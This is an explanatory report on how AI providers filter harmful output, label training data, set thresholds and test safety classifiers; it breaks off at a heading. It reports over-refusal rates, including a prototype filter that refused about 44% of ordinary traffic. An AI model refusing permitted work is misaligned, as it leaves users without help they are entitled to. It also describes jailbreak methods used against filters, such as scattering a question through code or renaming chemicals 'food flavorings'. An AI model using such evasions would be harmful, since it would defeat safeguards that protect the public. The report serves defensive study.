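# Safety standards for generative AI: filtering harmful output, restricting disinformation and blocking abusive users

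## How harmful output is prevented: the safeguards in order

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in answer to a request, or prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. A system that can write a cover letter can also write a threat or a scam email, so the company that runs it (the provider) adds checks. Some act before the model answers, some while it answers, and some only weeks later. Providers use several checks mainly because each works from different information.

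### Three kinds of problem

Some content is harmful in itself, such as a threat, a method for growing a dangerous virus, or a sexual image of a child. Because the evidence is in the words or the picture, a classifier (a program that sorts text, images or sound into categories) can look for it there and block the content.

Disinformation is harder to catch because a false statement about where to vote looks just like a true one. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body, defines misinformation as "wrong information or information intended to deceive". Catching wrong information requires facts from outside the conversation, and catching deception requires some sign of the person's intent. Providers therefore rely partly on measures that don't block output. Anthropic's *Building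 safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives an example from the 2024 US election. Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information, then added a banner that pointed people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote.

Blocking one request does little to stop a person who keeps trying to misuse the service, since they can reword the request and send it again. The provider has to act on that person's account, and for that it needs a record of what the account has done over time.

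### One request, from sign-in to review

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a realistic photograph of a town's mayor taking an envelope of cash.

A service has some information about an account before a request arrives. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes one check that uses it, in which ChatGPT estimates whether an account likely belongs to someone under 18 and gives teenagers extra protections. The estimate can be wrong, so OpenAI lets adults who were moved to the teenage version verify their age and move back. Risk ratings work similarly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. But account checks happen before the user has asked for anything, and a new account has no history to assess.

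The input filter checks the request before the model answers. It might reject any prompt that names a public figure, but users can easily get around a list of names by misspelling one. ETSI recounts how users of Microsoft's image tool Designer, which had such a filter, still produced sexually explicit pictures of Taylor Swift this way. The text of a request also does not reveal its purpose. The person asking for the mayor's picture may be a satirist, and ETSI notes that filters struggle to separate satirical requests from malicious ones.

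An input filter can also steer the model's answer instead of blocking it. When an Anthropic classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the service can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives with every conversation. Anthropic stops the model from answering only in a narrow set of cases. It also compares digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images that users upload to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This method detects only images that someone has already found and recorded.

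The next safeguard is the model itself. Refusal training teaches it to decline some requests, and it can take the earlier conversation into account. A trained model can still answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, an error called over-refusal. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on biology questions, counting only the models' own responses and not the other safeguards. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous prompts, compared with 94.3% for Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.1% for Sol.

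The output filter checks what the model has produced, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, describes an elaborate version for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. It has two parts:

- While the larger models write, classifiers monitor the patterns of activity inside them. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the text on the user's screen and a separate check examines it. The service then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.
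- A fast classifier also scans the messages in every conversation, and has only to decide whether they touch on one of the sensitive subjects. If they do, a slower model that reasons about the content works out which type of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks the high-risk ones.

On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, the scanning system flagged 87.7% of the prompts, 89.7% of the answers and 94.8% of the cases overall. In cybersecurity, it flagged 80.6% of cases overall, missing about one in five. For other kinds of content, the response is often milder. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists a warning, a blocked answer, or a block on sharing the chat.

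The mayor's picture could well pass an output filter because it contains no nudity or violence. The harm comes from the claim that the scene took place, and the filter has no access to the caption that the user will later add on social media.

A picture leaves the service with a provenance mark, which is a visible label, a hidden watermark or data embedded in the file, showing that AI made it. The mark prevents nothing by itself, but a newspaper or social media platform can use it to find out where the picture came from. However, ETSI points out that people can strip embedded data with ordinary editing tools, and that repeated editing and compression can damage a watermark. A label also does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is still humiliated when everyone knows the image is fake.

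The last safeguards are the log and the later review of the account. The provider can notice only at this stage that the same person has ordered pictures of forty mayors in forty towns. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. Anthropic looks for patterns by having software summarise each interaction and then analyse an account's summaries together. It says this reveals automated influence operations that might look like violations only in aggregate. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service, scores customers on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the conduct looks intentional, for example because of repeated attempts to break the safeguards. A second, usually automated, review then checks the flagged material,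 and employees may step in when its result is too uncertain. The outcome can range from a warning to a ban.

Review covers more than any other safeguard here, but it happens late, when the pictures may already be circulating. It is also limited to what the provider is allowed to store and read. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data opt out of human review, and warns that detection may then be less accurate. Review can also miss a careful abuser who splits up the work. OpenAI lists among its threats a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. In a February 2026 report on malicious users, OpenAI added that they may use different AI models at different points in an operation, in which case no single provider has the full record.

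### Who controls which safeguard

A provider controls all of these steps in its own app, but much of the public uses the same models through a deployer, a business that builds its own product on a provider's model. The deployer's software sends each request to the provider through an API, a connection between programs. The deployer gets refusal training automatically because it comes with the model. The users' accounts belong to the deployer.

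That split leaves gaps. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), a study by the US think tank Center for American Progress, compared the policies of six large AI companies and found that a model's developer may have no contact with a deployer's users. For instance, Snapchat's chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, but a user who reported a bad answer in the app reached only Snapchat. All six companies offered filtering tools, but deployers were largely free to leave them off. Only Microsoft required deployers to get approval before weakening its monitoring.

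The other gap is in identifying users, because a provider may receive the traffic of thousands of people as if it came from one customer. Microsoft says its standard abuse monitoring works at the level of the customer's resource and can analyse individual users only if the deployer sends an identifier with each request. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves that choice to the deployer and asks for identifiers in scrambled form to protect privacy. Without identifiers, a provider may be able to stop one abuser only by acting against the whole product.

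Deployers have the advantage of being able to narrow what the product does. Anthropic suggests limiting users to a fixed set of prompts, or the model to a particular collection of documents. A chatbot that can discuss only a shop's returns policy is of very little use to an abuser, but a general-purpose assistant can't be restricted this way.

Almost none of the safeguards above apply to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The original developer can't check accounts, filter requests or review logs. Only the training remains, and ETSI notes that other people can usually remove the built-in safeguards or train the model further on harmful material. ETSI also reports that many harmful deepfakes, especially sexual images made without consent, come from open-source systems or from systems built by states. Stricter filters at the big commercial services don't prevent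 these deepfakes.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A classifier usually produces a score, and the provider chooses a threshold above which the service acts. Any threshold leads to some mistakes. For example, if 10 of 100 messages are harmful, a filter might flag 8 of them along with 4 harmless messages, and miss the other 2.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 8 | 2 false negatives |
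| Harmless (90) | 4 false positives | 86 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, here 4 out of 90, or about 4.4%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The biology and cybersecurity percentages above are recall figures. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives.

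Harm is far rarer in real traffic than in this example. Before release, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns of conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. With the same error rates, the filter in the example would catch about 7 of those turns and wrongly flag more than 4,400 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 67% to under 0.2%. This is a good reason to put a second check behind a fast classifier, and to look closely before banning anyone because of a flag.

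### From advice to law

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models through an API in June 2020, and later wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published advice for the industry, *Best practices for deploying language models*. They recommended publishing rules against misuse such as spam and fraud, and enforcing them with rate limits, content filters, monitoring for unusual activity, and approval of applications before launch. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the advice. The companies that published it expected it to change significantly. It did not mention age checks, provenance marks or the police, but OpenAI now estimates users' ages and says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Governments have also begun to make some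 safeguards compulsory.

The 2022 advice was voluntary, and a reader of any AI safety document should first check whether it binds anyone. A company policy is a set of rules that a provider writes and enforces for its own service and can change. A technical standard sets out a common way for companies to do or measure something, and it is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A law, including the regulations that public authorities issue, applies whether or not a company agrees.

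A document called a standard can be voluntary or mandatory. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard consists of ten guardrails that no organisation has to adopt, while companies must follow China's GB 45438-2025. According to ETSI, a separate Chinese government measure requires providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's data, and the standard specifies the format, including where the letters "AI" may appear. A provider elsewhere that labels its pictures only under its own policy could stop at any time.

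## Writing the rules and building the filter

Before a provider can build a filter, someone has to write rules for what it should catch. Labelers apply these rules to training examples, and reviewers later use them to decide whether a flag was right. A vague rule can cause errors in both labeling and review.

### Harm categories and severity levels

A rulebook usually starts with harm categories. Microsoft uses four in the filters of Foundry, its platform for building AI products: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. OpenAI's moderation service uses narrower categories. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists harassment, advice on committing illicit acts, and sexual content involving anyone under 18 among them. *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, including defamation, privacy and specialised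 advice on elections or health. A Chinese standard discussed later lists 31 risks.

Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that the field has no common set of categories, so two filters described as covering violence may catch different things. For example, Microsoft puts stalking under violence and lists bullying under hate, violence and self-harm.

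A category alone can't separate a crude insult from a call for genocide, so Microsoft also grades content at four severity levels. For violence in text, they work roughly like this:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Safe | Violent words in harmless contexts such as news, history, medicine or sport ("You are the bomb!") |
| Low | Violent scenes in fiction that don't glorify violence; personal experiences of violence |
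| Medium | Threats, violent fantasies, moderately graphic descriptions, instructions for hurting someone |
| High | Terrorist propaganda and recruitment, plans for an attack |

Microsoft by default filters everything rated medium or above for text models from its catalogue. News reports, medical texts and most fiction should therefore pass, but historical texts may not. The rules list history as a safe context, but they also rate "historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification" as medium. A sentence from a school textbook could fit either level, so the default filter might allow it or block it.

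The self-harm rules create a different problem, because a strict filter can block messages from people seeking help. Microsoft's example of low-severity content is a message from someone who describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default filter allows this message, but a deployer that chose the strictest setting to protect vulnerable users would block it.

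Exceptions for research and professional use are hard to write because anyone can claim to be a nurse. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) instead treats an answer as harmful when it is specific enough to act on. Its rulebook has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and for each harmful subject the training data also includes acceptable answers that use the same vocabulary, such as a historical account of chemical attacks in the First World War. The same test works for fiction, since a reader can follow a working recipe even if a character in a story reads it aloud.

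OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and sending unclear cases to a person. The guide's sample spam policy lists "HeLLo CLICK here FAST" as allowed, because ugly formatting alone doesn't make a message spam.

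That sample policy also labels every item twice, once for what it contains and once for what it requests. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is a request for spam but contains none. A chatbot's rulebook needs this distinction because the input filter checks requests and the output filter checks the content of responses. A harmful request can also get a harmless response, as when someone asks how to commit arson and the model explains how fire investigators work.

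### When careful labellers disagree

Suppose two people are labelling the comment "Someone should teach that referee a lesson" under Microsoft's violence rules. The first reads it as a call to beat up the referee and marks it medium. The second has heard football fans say this every weekend and marks it safe. Both have read the rules properly, but the comment doesn't contain the information that would settle the matter, such as whether the writer also posted the referee's address.

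Suppose the training data contains 100 comments like this, half of them labelled harmful. During training, a classifier gives each comment a score *p* between 0 and 1 and is penalised more the further the score is from the label. If a share *q* of the labels say "harmful", the average penalty under the usual formula is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The classifier therefore learns to score these comments at about 0.5. A threshold of 0.45 blocks all of them and a threshold of 0.55 blocks none, so a small change in the threshold decides a question that the rulebook left open.

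The damage is worse if the labellers split the work by subject. If the first labeller handles all the sports comments, the classifier may learn that angry talk about sport is violent. Each comment has only one label, so no one will see a disagreement in the data.

Disagreement of this kind is common. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a set of prompts picked because a strong filter had misjudged them. On a simple choice between harmful and harmless, the labellers reached a kappa of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each labeller flagged half the prompts, that would mean they agreed on about 78%. Training a classifier on these new labels instead of the original ones slightly raised its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811.

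Language models used in place of human labellers also disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several models as labellers on BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the samples. Extrapolating from the models, the paper estimates that relabelling the collection with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.

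Some disagreements arise from who the labellers are. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a comment was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings to comments targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A majority vote won't fix this if most labellers are outsiders, and the resulting filter may silence the people it is meant to protect.

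The wording of the question also matters. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the labelling question defines a toxic comment partly as one "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Two people can honestly answer differently because one may be harder to drive away. The question does offer "hard to say" as an answer.

A provider should find out why labellers disagree before it decides what to do. *ToxiREX* (2026) sorts disagreements into plain errors, answers that differ but are both correct, disagreements that follow from an earlier one, and those that fit none of these categories. More training for labellers can reduce errors, but a real difference in interpretation needs a clearer rule or its own label. The filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has such a label, "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode as safe, so the deployer chooses openly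 between them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which covers image filters, uses a vote to decide which attributes an image shows and an explicit rule to turn those attributes into a label, so an auditor can see whether a bad label came from the vote or the rule.

### Keyword lists and image hashes

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The service converts a message to a standard form, such as by making it all lower case, compares it with the list, and acts on any match. This takes almost no computation, and anyone can see why the filter blocked a message. *Azure Content Safety*, a guide to using Microsoft's moderation service, describes such lists as an addition to a classifier. The Chinese standard also calls for a keyword library.

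OpenAI's guide says that rules of this kind handle clear-cut cases well but handle satire and coded language poorly. A list that includes "bomb" blocks the harmless sentence "You are the bomb!", an example from Microsoft, but lets a misspelled threat through. Keyword lists work best for strings with no innocent use, such as the web address of a known scam.

Hash matching compares uploads with a database of known illegal images. An ordinary hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so image filters often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Accepting looser matches catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless images that look similar. The check is fast, and the provider doesn't have to store the illegal images. However, it is little use for checking a model's output, because a newly generated picture won't be in the database.

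### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can label content that no one has seen before. The developer collects thousands of examples, has them labelled under the rulebook, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier is not given the policy. It has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes. But it is fast and cheap to run, and with enough good examples it can be very accurate.

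Most of the cost comes before launch. Singh and colleagues explain that labelling requires trained reviewers to read or look at disturbing material, and that developers can't legally share some of the images. Language coverage depends on the training data. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

A classifier can also rely on the wrong cues. Lenin and colleagues describe filters that flag "crack" in an answer about pastry and "coke" in one about drinks. They found a less obvious fault in an early version of their own output filter. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It had learned to classify the question and largely ignore the answer. In the training data, nearly 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the very beginning, so the label could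 usually be predicted from the question alone.

To correct this, they trained the filter on another 106,043 answers aimed at its mistakes. About half of the unsafe answers started harmlessly and turned harmful partway through. They then averaged the old and new versions of the filter, which cut false positives by 38% across six tests. A developer looking only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the fault.

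### Models that read a written policy

A language model can apply the rulebook directly. The developer sends it the policy and the content, and it returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. When the policy changes, the developer edits the text and doesn't need to retrain the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and OpenAI recommends the approach for new kinds of harm, subtle subjects, and cases where a developer has few examples.

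*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a quicker version that asks one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The filter doesn't write out an explanation. It computes how strongly the model favours each answer, as two numbers *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and turns them into a score:

score = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

A score of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. The instruction can also ask for strict, moderate or lenient judgment.

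The main drawback of models that reason at length is how much computing power they use. OpenAI says that in some of its launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computing power used. This is one reason for the fast first check described earlier. OpenAI also sometimes shows the answer while the slower check is still running.

Accuracy is also limited. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test applied several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every label was right, so a score below 50% does not mean that most individual decisions were wrong. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that adding more policies to one request lowers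 accuracy slightly. Policies of about 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) seem to work best.

Singh and colleagues' filter can give a verdict with or without an explanation. Adding explanations did not consistently make its verdicts more accurate. They are more useful to a person who has to check the decision.

### Probes that use the model's internal activity

While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The developer finds the weights by training the probe on harmful and harmless conversations. The monitors inside GPT-5.6 also look for patterns in a model's activity.

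Probes need very little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work while the model is still answering raises the labelling problem again. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening, but one later turns harmful. If the label covers the whole conversation, that opening appears once as harmful and once as harmless, and ordinary training pushes its score to 0.5, as with the comments about the referee. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that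 one odd word doesn't get an answer flagged. Each change made attacks on the probe less successful, and using both worked best.

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a deployer that uses the model through an API can't add one. The probe also depends on the activations of the particular model it was trained on. The researchers' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

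### Filters for images

Older image filters, like trained text classifiers, have a fixed list of categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that a detector trained only on sexual images can't find extremist propaganda. Later systems compare a picture with written descriptions, so they can look for new subjects, but they make only coarse distinctions. The newest filters are vision-language models, which process images and text together and can apply a written policy.

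Context is even harder to judge in a picture than in a sentence. Microsoft rates non-sexual nudity in images as safe, nudity in artwork as low and "soft nudity in artwork" as medium. Labellers will sometimes disagree about how to rate a painting.

Training images are also scarce. Shieldstral's developers had 45.2 million text samples from public collections but only about 4.5 million samples with images, and they point out that a language model can't generate unsafe pictures as it can unsafe text. To add more image samples, they used ordinary photographs as safe examples and asked many questions about the same image. They labelled an image with text unsafe if either part was unsafe. That rule seems to miss pairs that are harmful only together, such as a photograph of someone's front door with the words "he's home alone until six".

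Singh and colleagues tested their filter on harmless diagrams, exam questions and scanned documents, and the documents caused the most false positives. They suggest this is because forms and scanned pages resemble private information. A company that wants a chatbot to process invoices should test for such errors before launch.

Image and video generators build their output in stages, so a filter can also intervene during generation. OpenAI says its reasoning filter checks the output of its image generator and its video model, Sora 2, step by step and can block an unsafe result before it is finished.

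### Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it built and then rebuilt one filter. The filter targets only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 rulebook for chemical weapons lists planning a school shooting and creating a phishing scam among the subjects that the classifier should let through, which leaves them to other safeguards.

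Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless subjects. Purifying restricted chemicals was on the harmful list, and explaining school chemistry was on the harmless one. They then built the filter in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests on all the subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers.
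2. Software translated and paraphrased these examples, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
3. The team trained an input filter and an output filter on the results, and added ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false positives.
4. The output filter scored the answer at every token and stopped it when the score passed the threshold.

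Without the examples based on the harmless list, the filters caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false positives.

In a programme where 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early prototype, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was unusable in a real product.

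The improved version was more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week, and the results showed that the automated test was a poor guide to what determined people could do. The system held for five days, but by the end four people had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

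Further testing exposed a weakness in checking the two sides of a conversation separately. In one type of attack, the user scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to put them together, so the input filter didn't detect the question. In another, the user told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the output filter treated the answer as a cooking lesson. These tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. An attacker might still find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

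The 2026 system fixes this by judging each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A single large classifier needed too much compute to do this for every exchange, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first check that sends suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first check doesn't refuse anything itself, so many false positives are acceptable. In the final version, a probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two results, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so one may catch an attack that the other misses.

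Cunningham and colleagues compared four successive designs. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Added computation (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
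| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a costlier one | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final design needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the design adds roughly 1% in total to the computation of a large model.

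Anthropic's reported 87% drop in the refusal rate, to 0.05%, is measured against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the table, the older design refuses only 0.073% of queries, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. One refusal in 2,000 queries is still low. The figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it.

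The security rates are less certain than their decimal places imply. The last three are based on two, five and one discoveries, and a single discovery in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate several times higher. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, but experts working outside the reward programme found some for the previous design, using substantial effort and automated tools.

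### What to do after a flag

A filter only produces a signal, and the provider has to decide how to respond. The main options differ in how much harm they prevent and how much they annoy users with innocent requests.

- Blocking the whole answer is safest, but the service has to hold back the text until the check is complete, so everyone waits.
- Stopping mid-answer keeps the chat fast. The user may already have read something harmful, and an innocent user is left with half an answer.
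- Rewriting replaces the harmful part with a safe version, such as the dangers of a drug without the dose. The new text needs its own check.
- A warning lets the user continue. It suits mild or doubtful cases, and does little to stop someone who means harm.
- Sending the case to a person brings better judgment, but it is slow and costly. OpenAI's sample spam policy reserves escalation for malicious messages such as phishing.

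The provider has to test the action that follows a flag as well as the classifier. During the 2025 prototype trial, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak only because of this error.

### Choosing a threshold

In theory, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of harm, the filter should block when the score is higher than *B* / (*B* + *M*), where *B* is how bad it is to block something harmless and *M* is how bad it is to miss something harmful. The threshold should be 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. A warning harms an innocent user less than a block does, so it can have a lower threshold, and one filter can use different thresholds for different actions.

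In practice, a filter's scores rarely match the actual probability of harm, because training data contains far more harmful content than live traffic does. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, for example, about 30% of the answers were unsafe. If a filter trained on such data gives messages in a real service a score of 0.5, that doesn't mean half of them are harmful.

Providers can instead decide how many false positives they will accept. To allow 0.1%, a developer can run the filter on 10,000 harmless conversations and set the threshold to flag only the 10 with the highest scores. The developer then measures how many known attacks the filter catches at that setting. Cunningham and colleagues set their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output filters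 and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits. One limit was that false positives on longer WildChat conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

A filter's average false positive rate can be low even when one group of users gets most of the errors. The 2025 system barely affected ordinary traffic and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but it flagged 26% of a harder set of chemistry questions. Chemists would have found it far more annoying than the overall figure suggests, so a provider should also measure false positives for the people who work closest to the forbidden subject.

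Filters that score an answer token by token need an extra rule, because a single high score may be a fluke. Qwen3Guard's streaming version acts only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Lenin and colleagues' filter stops an answer if two consecutive scores reach 0.70 or if any single score reaches 0.975. For example, scores of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.72 would stop the answer, but 0.40, 0.75 and 0.50 would not. The higher limit is for very short answers, since a harmful reply may be only one word long.

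Deployers should also check what a setting does, whatever its name. Microsoft's documentation describes the "Low" threshold as the least restrictive and "High" as the most restrictive. These descriptions are reversed, because the same documentation says that "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "High" flags only the most severe content. A deployer that chose "High" to get strict filtering would get lenient filtering instead.

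### Open filters that anyone can run

An open-weight model comes without the provider's filters, but a business that runs one can add its own. Several developers have released open filters with few enough parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to run on a single server.

| Filter | Year | Size (billions of parameters) | Checks | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Text | "Controversial" label; a version that checks answers as they appear |
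| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 or 120 | Text | Applies any written policy and gives reasons |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 | Text and images | Answers a yes-or-no question about the content |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | 4 | Text and images | 12 languages, custom policies, optional reasons |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 2026 | 0.8 | Text | Checks every token of an answer; separate version for 17 languages |

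Some filters are even smaller, such as GLiGuard, which *Opir* (2026) lists at 300 million parameters. Filters of these sizes are rarely too slow to use. Nemotron took 76 milliseconds to judge an image with text when handling one request at a time. HaloGuard added 0.37 milliseconds per token while checking 64 answers at once on a single high-end chip.

The filters vary more in what they cover. *TRACE* (2026) describes Google's older ShieldGemma as covering four types of risk, so it would miss fraud or self-harm unless they fell under "dangerous content". *TRACE* also found that only three of the filters it tested, including OpenAI's and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, explain their verdicts. Nemotron accepts only one image at a time and can't check video, sound or multi-page documents.

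An attacker can download an open filter too, and practise against it in private until something gets through. Singh and colleagues, who released their training data along with the model, warn that the examples could help people work out where the boundaries lie. Deployers can make an attacker's practice less reliable by changing the filter's original policy or threshold, or by adding a second filter of a different type.

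## Testing an output filter

A filter that blocks every answer catches all the harm, so a test has to include harmless cases too. It also has to cover the rest of the service, because the model may already refuse much of what the filter would catch. A full test has six steps:

1. Collect harmful cases, and harmless cases that look similar.
2. Send them through the whole service with every safeguard switched on.
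3. Grade what the user would have received.
4. Report two error rates: the share of harmful cases that got through and the share of harmless cases that the service blocked.
5. Measure both errors again on live traffic.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the filter, the policy or the threshold.

### Harmless cases that look harmful

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, it matched a request for bomb-making instructions with one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed over the decades. Such pairs show whether a filter recognises harm or only the words that often go with it. PromptGuard, an open filter from Meta, flagged 100% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. It would have come first in a test with only harmful prompts, although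 Meta trained it for a different task, spotting attempts to manipulate a model.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a filter is more likely to flag harmless content or miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as filters on seven combined public test sets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Llama 3.1 8B was 54% accurate, flagging 85% of the harmless content and missing 8% of the harmful content. OLMo 2 7B was 68% accurate, flagging 10% of the harmless content but missing 54% of the harmful content.

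The harmful cases in a test shouldn't be too easy to detect. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a test of one filter at one threshold on two public sets of prompts. The harmful prompts from AdvBench were easy for the filter, which gave them an average score of 0.98, and the service answered only 0.4% of them. It answered 7.5% of the harmful prompts from XSTest, which were written as counterparts to harmless ones.

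Testers also have to decide in advance how to label requests that are partly acceptable. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber built to keep its AI agents to their assigned tasks. Some of the test cases combined a valid request, such as a booking, with an improper one, and the filter blocked 92.2% of these. The false positive rate was 17.1% when the researchers labelled the mixed requests as acceptable and 3.6% when they labelled them as unacceptable, although the filter had made the same decisions.

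Difficult look-alikes are good for finding a filter's faults, but they exaggerate how often ordinary users will encounter those faults. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns against treating its own filter's scores on deliberately difficult cases as rates for real traffic. A provider therefore also needs to test the filter on a sample of everyday requests.

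### Running the whole service

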